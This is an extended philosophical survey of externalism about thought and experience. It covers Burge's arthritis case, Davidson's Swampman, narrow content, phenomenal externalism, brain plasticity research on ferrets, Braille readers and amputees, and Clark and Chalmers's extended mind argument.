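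Burge starts from an ordinary report of what the patient thinks and takes it literally, so his argument does not need a step from word meaning to belief. It depends mainly on the premise that someone can have a belief involving a notion he only partly understands. If that is right, the argument applies well beyond diseases and chemical substances, since people partly misunderstand words of every kind. Burge mentions words for colours, artefacts, social roles and actions.

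Tim Crane rejects the premise in this case. The patient has the same dispositions in both versions, so Crane sees no reason to give him different concepts. In Crane's view, the patient has the concept of tharthritis in both versions and lacks the concept of arthritis, so his belief about his thigh was true all along and he was wrong only about the word. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* quotes a similar argument from Kent Bach, that the patient's odd inferences are evidence that he has some other notion.

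Davidson makes a related complaint in *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987). He had once thought that only joint inflammation caused by calcium deposits counted as arthritis. Suppose he and his better-informed friend Arthur both say that Carl has arthritis. Someone might casually report that they believe the same thing, but when relaying their opinions to a doctor by telephone, he would add that Davidson thinks arthritis must involve calcium. Davidson concludes that the simple report was not quite right, though he admits that Burge could call it literally correct but misleading.

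The patient's reaction is some evidence for Burge. If he had meant tharthritis all along, the doctor would not have contradicted him, and he could have answered that he was using the word more broadly. Crane's view also implies that the many people who know little more about elms than that they are trees never think about elms, which is hard to accept. Still, we report beliefs loosely in everyday life, and we often take people at their word when precision doesn't matter. Burge's case is therefore more convincing as a description of how we report beliefs than as proof that the patient's own grasp of his illness would differ.

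### Swampman and causal history

Davidson accepted that thoughts depend on things outside the thinker, and he offered his own example. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and reduces Davidson, standing nearby, to his elements. By coincidence, it also turns the tree into his exact physical replica, made of different molecules. The replica, Swampman, walks away and moves into Davidson's house. No one can tell it from Davidson, and it seems to greet his friends in English and write philosophy.

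Swampman differs from Davidson only in his past. He has the same kind of body and lives in the same surroundings, among speakers of the same language. Davidson concludes that Swampman cannot recognise anyone, since he has never met anyone, and that the sounds he makes mean nothing. On this view Swampman has no thoughts at all, whereas Oscar's twin has thoughts that differ from Oscar's. In a footnote Davidson explains that he isn't denying that an accidental or artificial creature could think. Swampman "simply needs time" to build up a suitable history of contact with the world.

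The argument relies on a principle about how both words and thoughts get their content, so Davidson needs no separate step from one to the other. If someone comes to accept a certain sentence when, and only when, they see the moon, the sentence probably means that the moon is there, and the thought it expresses is probably about the moon. People can learn the word "moon" without seeing the moon, but Davidson thinks that all thought and language must rest on some direct connections of this sort. Swampman has no such connections when he leaves the swamp.

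Davidson applies the same principle to Twin Earth. If Oscar and his twin exchanged planets, each would speak falsely when he first pointed at the local liquid and called it "water". Oscar would be surrounded by XYZ, but his word would still apply to H2O because he learned it among H2O. So even in Putnam's case, a person's past dealings with a liquid may determine content, rather than the liquid now around him.

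*Why 'Swampman' would not even get as far as thinking it was Davidson* discusses an objection from Ernie Lepore and Kirk Ludwig, who think that Swampman conflicts with the rest of Davidson's philosophy. Davidson explained meaning by asking how an interpreter could make sense of an unknown language. The interpreter matches the sentences that people accept with the things around them that prompt their acceptance. This takes knowledge of the speakers' surroundings and dispositions, but not of how they learned their words, so the interpreter would understand Swampman. Davidson could add a requirement about the past, but Lepore and Ludwig think that he would then have to stop treating the interpreter's standpoint as basic. *Why 'Swampman'* also questions whether the replica is possible, partly because something that has just come into existence is not yet in motion. This objection seems weaker,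 because the velocities of a body's particles are part of its physical state, and a true duplicate would share them.

Given Lepore and Ludwig's objection, someone can consistently accept Twin Earth and reject Davidson's verdict on Swampman. If the content of a person's thoughts depends on their present surroundings and on how they are disposed to respond to them, Swampman can think about houses from the start, because he is disposed to respond to houses as Davidson did. Twin Earth is therefore better support for the claim that surroundings matter than Swampman is for the claim that a creature without a past has no thoughts.

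### Sunburn is on the skin

Davidson rejected the idea, suggested by Putnam's slogan about the head, that a belief about water is partly located out in the lakes. He compared such beliefs to sunburn. A burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, so an identical burn caused by a lamp would not be sunburn. But sunburn is still located entirely in the skin. Philosophers say that the sun partly "individuates" the burn, meaning that it helps make the burn the kind of thing it is.

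Contact with water may likewise be part of what makes a state of Oscar's a belief about water, even though the state is entirely inside him. Similarly, a banknote in a wallet depends for its status on the central bank that issued it, but isn't partly inside the bank. So content externalism leaves room for Davidson's view that every mental event is a physical event. A philosopher can also accept content externalism and reject the extended mind, the view that some vehicles of mental states lie partly outside the body, or do the reverse.

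### Dry Earth and doubts about intuitions

Paul Boghossian's *What the Externalist Can Know A Priori* (1997) tests externalism with Dry Earth, a planet that has no watery liquid. Its inhabitants are our internal duplicates, but they are under the illusion that a clear liquid fills their lakes and comes out of their taps. An externalist has to say what they are thinking when they say "water is wet". It would be odd to answer that they are thinking nothing, because the sentence seems as meaningful to them as it does to us.

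Suppose instead that the inhabitants of Dry Earth have a real concept of water that refers to nothing, like our concept of a unicorn. The unicorn concept is naturally seen as built out of other concepts, such as horse and horn. Most externalists think that our concept of water is simple, meaning that it isn't built out of others. The inhabitants of Dry Earth would then have a compound concept where we have a simple one, although nothing inside our heads differs. That seems strange, because how a thought is put together seems like something that should depend only on what is inside the head.

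Some externalists reply that even the structure of a thought can depend on the environment. Peter Ludlow defends this answer but concedes that it is uncomfortable. Others question whether every difference in structure requires an internal difference, or develop accounts of empty concepts that fit externalism. Dry Earth shows that externalists still need to explain thoughts about things that don't exist. But different liquids still make Oscar's belief and his twin's true, which was the original reason for distinguishing the two beliefs.

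Another objection is that Putnam simply decided what "water" meant in 1750. Eddy Zemach doubted that people who pointed at a lake before modern chemistry had picked out H2O and nothing else. *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that Putnam's verdict also depends on assuming that natural kinds have essences, an assumption that actual scientific classification does not support. Burge replies that anyone who counts XYZ as water must say the same about lookalikes of aluminium and helium, which he finds completely implausible. Davidson cared less about the example. He allowed that one could insist that "water" applies to anything sufficiently like water, and rested his case on how words in general become connected with things.

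Some philosophers distrust thought experiments such as Twin Earth. Robert Cummins thinks we need empirical research, not thought experiments, to learn what beliefs are. Edouard Machery, Ron Mallon, Shaun Nichols and Stephen Stich report that people's intuitions about such cases differ, and conclude that we can't use them to select the correct theory of reference. This is a good reason not to treat the verdict on Twin Earth as an observation. But externalism has other support. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, several theories of content imply it, including those that explain what a concept is about by its causal relations to things in the world. Each of these theories has difficulties, so none of them settles whether externalism is true.

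### Content that duplicates would share

Oscar and his twin both reach for a glass when they are thirsty, and it seems that their minds must share something that explains why they act alike. This is one reason some philosophers who accept externalism about ordinary, or "wide", content also believe in narrow content, which physical duplicates would share whatever their surroundings.

The simplest proposal is that both twins believe that the clear, drinkable liquid in front of them is wet. But Burge thinks his argument also works for words for observable qualities, such as "colourless". There may also be a Twin Earth case for "liquid", and if we removed every such word, we might not have enough left to say what the twins believe.

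In 1987 Fodor proposed that narrow content is a function from contexts to wide contents. A function in this sense takes an input and returns an output, as doubling takes 3 and returns 6. Let *n* be the narrow content that the twins express with "water is wet". Then:

*n*(Earth) = that water is wet

*n*(Twin Earth) = that twater is wet

The twins share *n* because it depends only on what is inside them, but they believe different things because their contexts differ. This proposal helps Fodor because he doesn't have to find a sentence that states what the twins have in common, and no ordinary sentence does.

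Robert Stalnaker and Ned Block object that *n* is not content at all. A belief's content can be true or false, but *n* yields something true or false only when combined with a context. Stalnaker thinks what remains is just syntax, meaning the state's functional or computational role. Similarly, we could define a function that takes the origin of a piece of printed paper and returns its value, so that paper from the central bank is worth ten pounds and identical paper from a forger is worth nothing. The genuine note and the forgery share this function, but nobody would call the function a kind of money.

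Two-dimensional semantics, which Lewis, Jackson and David Chalmers have applied to thoughts, tries to give the twins a shared content that has truth conditions. For example, if we treat Earth and Twin Earth as two ways the whole world might be, the truth of the thought "there is water in the lakes" depends on the world twice. The thinker's world helps to determine what the thought is about, and we can then ask whether that thought is true of either world.

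| | True of Earth? | True of Twin Earth? |
|---|---|---|
| Oscar's thought | Yes | No |
| His twin's thought | No | Yes |

The rows represent the wide contents, which differ. But the diagonal from top left to bottom right shows that each thought is true of its own thinker's world. Each twin would be right if the watery stuff of their own world, whatever it is, filled the lakes. Chalmers argues that a thinker can work out truth conditions of this kind without investigating the environment.

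This is a better candidate for content than Fodor's function, because it can be true or false. It is harder to apply to thoughts that rely on experts. Someone who cannot tell elms from beeches has nothing in mind that would pick out elms in every possible world, except perhaps that they are the trees that people around here call "elms". But probably not everyone who thinks about an elm is also thinking about a word.

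Another approach is the theory of phenomenal intentionality, according to which the most basic way for a mental state to be about something comes from its phenomenal character, and all other content derives from this. Terence Horgan and John Tienson, Brian Loar and Uriah Kriegel have defended versions of the theory. Many supporters say that if Oscar and his twin have the same experiences, their thoughts have the same content. But some philosophers argue that phenomenal character itself depends on the environment, in which case the twins might have different experiences. Expert-dependent thoughts are also a problem for the theory, since thinking about elms and thinking about beeches may feel exactly alike to someone who can't tell them apart.

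In 2018, Juhani Yli-Vakkuri and John Hawthorne argued against narrow content in general. They examined the various attempts to define it and concluded that no kind of content can easily be separated from the world. Such an argument has to be broad, because it is trivial to invent some content that duplicates share, for example by assigning the same content to every thought anyone has. It is much harder to find a shared content that also explains why people act and reason as they do. Even if someone found one, only part of local supervenience would survive, since the twins would share one kind of content but still differ in their ordinary beliefs.

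### Where the inside ends

So far "outside" has meant outside the body. Farkas (2003), in *What Is Externalism?*, argues that the dispute can't be about that boundary. She imagines Oscar suffering from meningitis in 1750, before anyone knew which bacterium caused it. His twin has a disease with the same symptoms and name, but a different bacterium causes it. If Oscar's thoughts about water differ from his twin's, his thought that meningitis is dangerous should differ too, for the same reason, even though the bacterium is inside his body.

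One could object that these two are not physical duplicates, so the case is irrelevant. Farkas replies by imagining that philosophers had always stipulated that the twins wear identical ties, and had concluded that thoughts do not supervene on bodies plus ties. The ties would add nothing to the argument, and she thinks the exact bodily match adds nothing either. This would explain why hardly anyone worried about the water in Oscar's body. Putnam later gave a version in which the twins have different body chemistry.

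Farkas also points out that Descartes, supposedly the model internalist, did not believe that the body fixes the mind. In her view, what matters is that the twins' situations are subjectively indistinguishable. If they exchanged places, everything would look and feel the same to them. Internalists believe that a thinker could notice anything that makes a difference to the content of their thoughts, and externalists deny this.

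Gertler (2012), in *Understanding the Internalism-Externalism Debate*, agrees that the skin is the wrong boundary but doubts that there is a right one. She tries several definitions of "intrinsic to the thinker". If it means the physical properties inside the skin, Descartes counts as an externalist. If it means whatever is inside the skin, physical or not, the meningitis case doesn't threaten internalism, although it should threaten it as much as the water case does. Farkas's definition rules out combining externalism with special knowledge of our own thoughts, whereas most externalists think the two are compatible. A more neutral definition counts properties as intrinsic if they require nothing distinct from the thinker, but it is nearly empty because applying it requires knowing where the thinker ends. Gertler concludes that no single thesis deserves the name "externalism", even though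 a bare majority of philosophers in a 2009 survey called themselves externalists.

In *On Being Internally The Same*, Gomes and Parrott try to rescue the debate with a definition close to Farkas's. They count two thinkers as internally the same if introspection could not distinguish their total states. They mean this impersonally, so it does not depend on what a particular individual notices.

Gertler makes a strong case that philosophers have used one label for several disputes. This is less of a problem for the question about duplicates, because local supervenience is clear enough to test when understood as a claim about everything inside a person's body. The meningitis case does not refute it, since the two sufferers differ internally. The aluminium case would refute it if Putnam is right about that case.

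### Knowing one's own thoughts

People usually know what they are thinking without investigating their surroundings. Externalism seems to threaten this, because the fact that Oscar is thinking about water depends partly on chemical facts he doesn't know. Boghossian sharpened the problem by imagining a woman who is moved to Twin Earth without her knowledge. After a long enough stay, her word "water" comes to mean twater, and her thoughts change with it, but she never notices. If she can't tell a water thought from a twater thought, it is unclear how she knows which she is having.

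Burge replied that we can know a thought without knowing the conditions that make it possible. When Oscar thinks "I am thinking that water is wet", the thought that water is wet is part of what he is thinking, so he cannot be wrong about which thought he is having. If he lived on Twin Earth for long enough, the thought and his thought about it would change together. Farkas considers this kind of self-knowledge too trivial, since a lost hiker who thinks "I am here" cannot be wrong but still doesn't know where she is.

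Michael McKinsey argued that combining externalism with self-knowledge has an absurd result. Oscar knows by reflection that he is thinking about water. If he also knew by reflection that such thoughts require water to exist, he could prove that water exists by reflection alone. Ball's *Twin-Earth Externalism and Concept Possession* (2007) denies that externalists must accept that Oscar could know of this requirement by reflection. Twin Earth suggests that contact with water is one way to acquire the concept of water, but not that it is the only way. Burge suggested that someone alone in a world without water could arrive at the concept by forming a theory about H2O.

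The puzzle does not clearly favour internalists who say that the brain fixes the content of thoughts. As Farkas notes, nobody knows the state of their own neurons by introspection either, so if a thought's dependence on unknown facts prevented self-knowledge, its dependence on the brain would too.

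## Whether the quality of experience depends on more than brain activity

When Oscar and his twin look at a glass of clear liquid, they may be thinking about different liquids, but presumably the liquids look the same to them. Many philosophers who accept externalism about thoughts are therefore internalists about experience. They believe that physical duplicates always have experiences with the same phenomenal character. Pautz's *How Can Brains in Vats Experience a Spatial World?* lists Ned Block, David Chalmers and Terence Horgan among the internalists, along with neuroscientists such as Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi. If they are right, a brain in a vat with exactly the same activity as the brain of someone sucking a lemon would also experience the taste of lemon.

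Phenomenal externalism is the view that phenomenal character depends partly on things outside the body. Its best-known defenders include Fred Dretske, William Lycan and Michael Tye. In Tye's words, "phenomenal character is in the world".

### Experience as tracking

Dretske, Lycan and Tye believe that what an experience represents determines its phenomenal character, and that what a state represents depends on its relations to the world. Together these claims imply that phenomenal character depends on relations to the world, so an internalist has to reject at least one of them. Block rejects the first, because he thinks experiences have felt qualities beyond anything they represent. Horgan agrees that phenomenal character and representation go together, but rejects the second claim because he thinks both depend only on what is inside the subject.

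Pautz opposes phenomenal externalism, but he gives what he considers the best argument for it. Suppose someone sees a ripe tomato against a white background. It must seem to anyone having exactly this experience that something round is there. This is true even in a hallucination, when there is nothing round in front of the person and probably nothing round in their brain. We therefore need to explain why this brain state is an experience of something round and not of something triangular. By itself, a pattern of nerve firing seems no more related to one shape than to the other. On the "tracking" account that Dretske and Tye defend, the pattern is an experience of roundness because round things cause it under normal conditions. A hallucination can involve the same pattern, so it represents roundness too.

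Dretske and Tye extend this account to colours, smells and other qualities. On their view, the redness we see is a physical property of the tomato's surface, its reflectance (the proportion of light it reflects at each wavelength), and what we smell is a chemical property. A brain that formed by chance in a vat and was never connected to anything round or red could not have the tomato experience, even if it matched the brain of someone who did. If so, local supervenience fails for experiences as well as for thoughts.

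Pautz admits that internalists have trouble explaining how the brain in the vat could represent roundness, since it has no suitable causal connection to round things. He concludes that they must treat such representation as irreducible, meaning that it is not identical with any causal or functional relation. He adds that materialist internalists can still say that the brain state grounds it. This position is consistent, but it will probably disappoint materialists who want to know how an experience comes to be about a shape.

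Block's Inverted Earth is a well-known argument on the other side. On this imaginary planet the sky is yellow and grass is red, but the inhabitants call the sky "blue" and the grass "green". Kidnappers take you there and fit you with lenses that reverse the colours, so everything looks normal to you. After many years, yellow skies have become the normal cause of the brain state that blue skies used to cause. The tracking account seems to imply that the sky now looks yellow to you, although you have never noticed a change. This is hard to believe, but Pautz points out that Block simply assumes the experience stays the same as long as the brain state does, which externalists deny. Horgan and John Tienson, whom Pautz quotes in *The Real Trouble with Armchair Arguments against Phenomenal Externalism*, think reflection makes it self-evident that phenomenal character is intrinsic, while Tye calls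 the same assumption "no more than a dogma".

### Edna, Paula and two vats

The tracking account depends on a disputed theory of representation. Fisher (2007), in *Why Nothing Mental is Just in the Head*, tries to refute internalism without relying on one. He imagines Pulse World, a planet that orbits a pulsar, a spinning star whose radiation hits the planet 100 times a second. The pulses would scramble a human brain, but the planet's Pulselings evolved with them. Their brains are much like ours but control very different bodies, and the pulses steer their brain activity so that it produces intelligent behaviour. A Pulseling who came to Earth would lose her mind without the pulses.

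Fisher imagines Edna, a human nervously playing the saxophone to an audience, and Paula, a Pulseling happily driving along a highway and feeling the wind through her tentacles. He supposes that, for a moment between two pulses, everything in Edna's head exactly matches everything in Paula's. Since Edna is hearing a saxophone and Paula is not, he concludes that their experiences, moods and beliefs must depend on more than what is in their heads.

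Fisher defends the possibility of such a match by describing what a pulse might do to a single neuron. If a neuron normally fires only when it receives two inputs at once, a pulse that supplied the equivalent of one input would make it fire on receiving just one more. A sufficiently complicated pulse could similarly change how every neuron works, so a brain that suits Edna's body could also control Paula's. The laws of nature may not allow such pulses, but Fisher needs them to be possible only in the sense that Putnam's XYZ is.

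An internalist might object that a brain driven by radiation isn't really thinking or feeling anything. Fisher replies that human brains also depend on outside help, such as oxygen-rich blood. If physicists discovered that our own sun emits pulses that we need in order to think, we would add the pulses to the list of things our brains need rather than conclude that nobody had ever had a thought.

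Edna and Paula have different bodies, so they aren't complete physical duplicates. Fisher's second case removes this difference. Between one pulse and the next, someone extracts both brains and puts them in identical vats with identical surroundings. Fisher relies on a principle he calls mental inertia, according to which a change outside a creature's head does not significantly alter the course of its mental states until that change affects something inside the head. By this principle, Edna's brain is still having the experience of playing the saxophone, and Paula's that of driving. Since the brains and their surroundings match, Fisher concludes that the difference in experience comes from their histories. On his view, a creature's mental states depend partly on which processes are normal for its brain, and its past, perhaps including its evolution, determines what is normal.

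The weak point in Fisher's argument is that the two brains match only briefly. With 100 pulses a second, the gap between pulses is at most a hundredth of a second. An internalist can say that an experience takes time, as a melody does, and supervenes on brain activity over a period rather than at an instant. Over half a second, about 50 pulses affect Paula's brain and none affect Edna's, so the activity in the two brains differs. The vats could keep the brains matched for longer, but Paula's brain would then be missing the pulses it needs, and we could no longer use mental inertia to infer what she was experiencing. The argument is more convincing for standing states, such as Paula's knowledge of the mathematics she learned at university, because she has that knowledge at every instant.

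### Colours that look alike

Pautz thinks the best case for internalism comes from experiments. His main example is colour. Suppose you see something blue, then something purple and then something green. The blue experience is more like the purple one than the green one. On the tracking account, what your experiences are like comes from the properties they track, so the blue object's reflectance should be more like the purple object's than the green object's. But if anything, the blue object's reflectance is more like the green object's, partly because purple surfaces typically reflect light from both ends of the spectrum.

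Brain activity matches how similar colours look better than external physical properties do. Gijs Brouwer and David Heeger recorded patterns of activity in V4, an area of visual cortex, while people looked at different colours. Colours that look similar produced similar patterns, and the patterns formed a circle like the hue circle when arranged by similarity. The pattern for blue was closer to the pattern for purple than to the pattern for green. Pautz describes such cases as "bad external correlation" combined with "good internal correlation".

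He reports similar results for other senses. Smells that seem alike often come from molecules with little in common, but they produce similar patterns in the brain areas that process smell. Loudness does not rise in proportion to the physical intensity of a sound. Pain intensity has a complicated relation to the strength, size and duration of the stimulus, but a roughly linear relation to firing rates in the brain areas involved in pain.

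That experiences vary with brain activity would not alone favour either side, because externalists also expect a change in experience to come with a change in the brain, which has to detect whatever it tracks. Pautz's argument needs evidence both that experiences resemble one another in ways that the tracked properties do not, and that the brain's responses resemble one another in those ways.

He strengthens the argument with hypothetical pairs of creatures, as *Wide Representationalism (About Qualia)*, a post on a philosophy blog, explains. Suppose creatures A and B track exactly the same surfaces, but their brains process the information differently, so they differ in which colours they find similar. They plausibly have different colour experiences. But if their experiences stand in the same causal relations to the same surfaces, the tracking account implies that their experiences are the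 same.

A defender of tracking could reply that blue and purple surfaces have something in common, since both affect human observers in similar ways. But that resemblance depends on the observers' nervous systems, which is what Pautz wants to show. Naive realists reply differently. They believe that when we see a tomato, the tomato itself is part of the experience, not merely its cause. *In Defense of the Armchair* argues that empirical findings refute this view only if combined with philosophical premises that naive realists already reject.

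Pautz makes a strong case that the brain's processing helps to determine which colours look alike. His case does not settle whether brain activity alone is enough for a colour experience, because the people Brouwer and Heeger scanned had been looking at coloured things all their lives. Pautz extends his conclusion to every kind of experience because a single account is simpler than two. The extension is least convincing for shape, since shapes that look alike generally are alike.

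### When cortex receives unusual input

Researchers can also investigate what determines the quality of an experience by studying what happens when part of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, starts receiving signals from an unusual source. Hurley and Noë's *Neural Plasticity and Consciousness* (2003) describes two possible outcomes. Suppose the area that normally responds to touches on the arm starts receiving signals from the face. The cortex "dominates" if activity there still feels like a touch on the arm, and "defers" to the source if it now feels like a touch on the face.

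Hurley and Noë's main example of dominance is the phantom limb. When touched on the face, some people who have lost an arm also feel a touch on the missing arm. The neuroscientist V. S. Ramachandran suggested that this happens because signals from the face have spread into the neighbouring brain area that used to serve the arm. Synaesthesia may be another example. Some people see colours when they hear words, and brain scans show that spoken words activate a colour area of their visual cortex.

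If deference occurs, the quality of an experience does not depend only on which area of the cortex is active. This would not refute internalism, because activity in the same area can have different patterns and effects at different times. Hurley and Noë say that deference is compatible with the supervenience of experience on the brain. They want to explain why activity in one area goes with seeing and activity in another with hearing, and they doubt that we can find the answer by looking only inside the brain.

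### Rewired ferrets

Mriganka Sur and colleagues operated on newborn ferrets so that nerve fibres from the eye connected to the part of the thalamus, deep in the brain, that normally relays signals about sound to auditory cortex. When the ferrets were adults, cells in their auditory cortex responded to light. Some responded most strongly to lines at a particular angle, as cells in visual cortex do, and the cells were arranged in an orderly map according to these angles.

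To find out how the ferrets used these signals, the researchers rewired only one side of the brain. They trained the ferrets to respond one way to lights and another way to sounds, presenting both to the normal side. When they then showed a light that only the rewired side could detect, the ferrets responded as they had learned to respond to lights. Damage to the normal visual pathway through the thalamus made no significant difference. But when the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets largely stopped responding to light, although they still responded to sound.

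Hurley and Noë treat this as deference across the senses, but they note Block's doubt that it shows a change in experience. The ferret's auditory cortex might serve a visual function without giving the ferret a visual experience, and the ferret can't report what it experiences.

In his 2009 book *Out of Our Heads*, Noë drew the much stronger conclusion from the ferrets that experience "can vary even though the neural activity underpinning it does not change". Aizawa (2010), in *Noë on Sur's Ferrets*, objects that the surgery did change the brain. A rewired auditory cortex has a different internal structure from a normal one, as the new map of angles shows. A test of Noë's claim would have to keep neural structure and activity fixed while experience varied, but in the ferrets the brain and the experience may have changed together. This objection seems decisive against the 2009 claim, but it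 does not affect the earlier, more modest claim that an area's location alone does not determine what its activity is like.

### Touch in the visual cortex

Hurley and Noë rely more on studies of blindness because people can report their experiences. Norihiro Sadato and colleagues scanned the brains of people who had been blind from birth or early life and found that their visual cortex became more active when they read Braille. In sighted people, visual cortex became less active during touch tasks.

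In 1997 Leonardo Cohen and colleagues tested whether activity in the visual cortex helps early-blind people read Braille. They used transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held near the head sends a magnetic pulse that briefly disrupts the cortex beneath it. When they stimulated the visual cortex during reading, the readers made about twice as many errors as when the coil discharged into the air. Some reported missing dots, extra dots, or dots that made no sense. Similar stimulation is known to disturb vision in sighted people, but it did not disturb their sense of touch. Cohen's group found neither the activity nor the disruption in people who had lost their sight at about 14 or later.

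Frith (2011), in *What brain plasticity reveals about the nature of consciousness*, describes another experiment, by Ron Kupers and colleagues. They trained people who had been blind from birth to recognise simple shapes with a device that turns a camera's picture into a pattern of touch on the tongue. After training, the task activated visual cortex, and magnetic stimulation of visual cortex produced sensations of touch. The same stimulation in a sighted person typically produces flashes of light, so Frith takes the result as evidence against cortical dominance.

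These reports are better evidence about experience than ferrets' behaviour is. But Aizawa's point still applies, because the visual cortex of someone blind from birth developed without signals from the eyes and so is probably not a duplicate of a sighted person's. The different sensations may therefore reflect different neural structure.

### Seeing through the skin

Experience can also change when the nerves still lead to the same places as before. In Paul Bach-y-Rita's tactile-vision devices, a camera worn on the head or shoulder controls a grid of vibrators on the user's back or thigh. At first, blind users feel only patterns on the skin. After practice, sometimes only a few minutes, they report perceiving objects at a distance, some partly hidden behind others. This happens only if they control the camera themselves. If it stays still or someone else moves it, they continue to feel only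 touch.

Hurley and Noë use this to support their explanation of why the senses feel different. Each sense has its own pattern of changes as we move. When we walk towards an object we are looking at, it takes up more of our view, and when we turn left, it shifts to the right. With the camera, signals from the skin follow the same pattern, which the user learns by moving around. Hurley and Noë think that this practical knowledge makes the new experience resemble vision. They expect dominance when unusual input has no such connection with movement, as when an experimenter strokes an amputee's face.

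Goggles that swap left and right provide a similar case. James Taylor reported in 1962 that, after long practice, a wearer came to see things in their true positions. The change happened piecemeal. After a lot of cycling, buildings looked normal while the writing on their signs still looked reversed. Charles Harris argued that vision had not changed at all. He thought the wearer's sense of where their limbs were had adapted to the reversed picture, which then came to seem normal. Even if Harris is right, some bodily experience changed without any rerouting of nerves.

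These cases show that how a signal feels can depend on how it fits in with a person's movements. But learning to use the camera or the goggles changes the brain, so they do not show that two people with identical brains could feel the same signal differently. It is also unclear how closely the camera users' experience resembles seeing. The users can still notice the vibrations on their skin if they attend to them, and those blind from birth have never seen anything to compare the experience with.

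### Maps that survive amputation

The study of brain plasticity has changed considerably since 2003. In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) deny that an area of cortex ever takes on a fundamentally new function after injury or the loss of a sense. They believe that what looks like a takeover is the area strengthening connections and abilities it already had.

They accept that the ferrets' auditory cortex let them respond to light. But detecting a light is a simple task, and nobody tested whether the animals used the new map of angles. Sur's group had suggested that the main sensory areas perform similar operations on any input. If so, auditory cortex may not have needed a new ability.

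The evidence from blind people looks less dramatic too. Makin and Krakauer point out that several "visual" areas also respond to touch or sound in sighted people. One area that responds when sighted people see body parts also responds when blind people feel them. In the Braille experiment, stimulating visual cortex disrupted reading more than stimulating the brain's touch area for the reading hand did, which would be strange if visual cortex had merely joined in processing touch. Stimulating visual cortex also makes it harder for blind people to process word meanings, so the reading errors may not have been errors of touch. The effects of repeated magnetic pulses can also spread to other parts of the brain. These are good reasons to doubt that visual cortex has become a touch area, although they do not fully explain why people reported extra dots.

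The case of amputees has changed most. In monkeys that had lost sensation from an arm, researchers found that touching the face activated the brain's hand area. Makin and Krakauer trace this to signals that cross over in the brainstem, and note that the hand area of ordinary people already contains some information about the face. They also question Ramachandran's reports, because experimenters asked amputees about their phantom hands without controlling for suggestion. In controlled tests, amputees reported feeling touches in the phantom hand no more often than in their intact hand, and no more often than people with both hands reported such sensations.

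Most earlier studies compared amputees with other people, so they could not show how an amputee's own brain had changed. In *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025) scanned three adults twice before they lost an arm and several times afterwards. The three had their last scans six months, 18 months and five years after the operation. During the scans, they moved individual fingers, pursed their lips and flexed their toes. After the operation, they tried to move the fingers of the phantom hand. The researchers also scanned 16 people with both arms over six months to see how much the brain's maps of the body vary without an amputation.

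The maps of the hand and lips stayed much the same. Six months after amputation, the pattern of activity for each phantom finger correlated strongly with the earlier pattern for the real finger (coefficients between 0.68 and 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match). Schone and colleagues also trained a computer program on scans from before the operation and used it to identify which phantom finger a person was moving. On the final scans, it was right about 90 percent of the time for two people and 67 percent for the third, well above chance for all three. Activity from the lips did not spread into the hand area.

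Three people is a small group, and all of them had vivid phantom sensations. The scans also showed slight signs that the fingers had become less distinct. But 26 people who had lost an arm an average of 23.5 years earlier had similar maps. *Revealing the neural fingerprints of a missing hand* (Kikkert, Kolasinski and colleagues, 2016) had already reported maps of individual missing fingers decades after amputation. The result may not hold for a brain that develops without a hand. *Complex pattern of facial remapping in somatosensory cortex* reports that the brain's map of the lips does not move into the missing hand's area in amputees, but facial remapping does occur in people born without a hand.

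Hurley and Noë's phantom-limb example has therefore lost most of its support. It required signals from the face to take over the arm's area in adults. It now seems doubtful that they do, or that touching the face has any special effect on a phantom hand. But the new findings fit the idea behind dominance, because activity in the hand area still accompanies feelings of a hand after the hand is gone. In one paralysed person, electrically stimulating this area produced sensations in a hand that had lost its feeling.

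The Braille studies are weaker evidence of deference than they seemed in 2003, because touch signals may not be new to visual cortex and the stimulation may not act only there. The ferrets are still a good example of auditory cortex guiding responses to light, but we don't know whether their experience changed. The amputation studies don't affect the evidence from synaesthesia, but Hurley and Noë did not know whether synaesthesia involves unusual connections and had no worked-out explanation of it. Nor do the amputation studies affect the evidence from the cameras and goggles, because experience changed there while each nerve still led to the same part of the cortex.

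## Access as a reason to count outside objects as part of the mind

The blind users of Bach-y-Rita's cameras rely on a device outside their bodies to perceive objects across a room. Clark and Chalmers (1998), in *The extended mind*, argue that an outside object can be part of someone's mind rather than just equipment that the mind uses. On their view, a notebook qualifies if its owner has access to the information in it much as other people have access to their memories. "Access" here means that the information is available for reasoning, report and the control of action. Clark and Chalmers allow that experiences may depend only on what is inside the head, so their claim is about beliefs and processes such as problem-solving.

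### Otto and Inga

Clark and Chalmers's first example is the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can turn a shape in imagination or press a button that turns it on the screen. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that a quarter turn takes about 1,000 milliseconds in imagination but only about 300 with the button, including the time to select the button. They also found that players often press it to find out whether a shape will fit, not just to position the shape. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the computer does. We would presumably count the implant's work as part of the player's thinking. The computer does the same work, so they see no reason to treat it differently just because it is outside the skull.

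This reasoning became known as the parity principle. Under this principle, something outside a person's head is part of their thinking if it does a job that we would readily call part of their thinking if it happened inside their head.

Clark and Chalmers next apply the idea to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. She believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Philosophers call this a standing belief, in contrast to an occurrent belief, which is currently in mind. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes useful information in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He hears about the same exhibition, looks up the address, and walks to 53rd Street. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto, too, believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked, because the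 notebook does for him what memory does for Inga.

One could say instead that Otto believed only that the address was in his notebook. Clark and Chalmers reply that this explanation takes "one step too many". Otto uses the notebook all the time, so we would have to mention it to explain almost everything he does. We don't explain Inga's walk by saying that she believed her memory contained the address. They admit that ordinary speakers might not use the word "belief" for Otto's notes, but they think we should, because the broader use groups states that explain action in the same way.

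### Beliefs on paper

Clark and Chalmers also describe Twin Otto, who is Otto's physical duplicate from the skin inwards but once wrote by mistake that the museum was on 51st Street. They say that Twin Otto believes it is on 51st Street. If they are right, two people with molecularly identical bodies can have different beliefs, and local supervenience is false.

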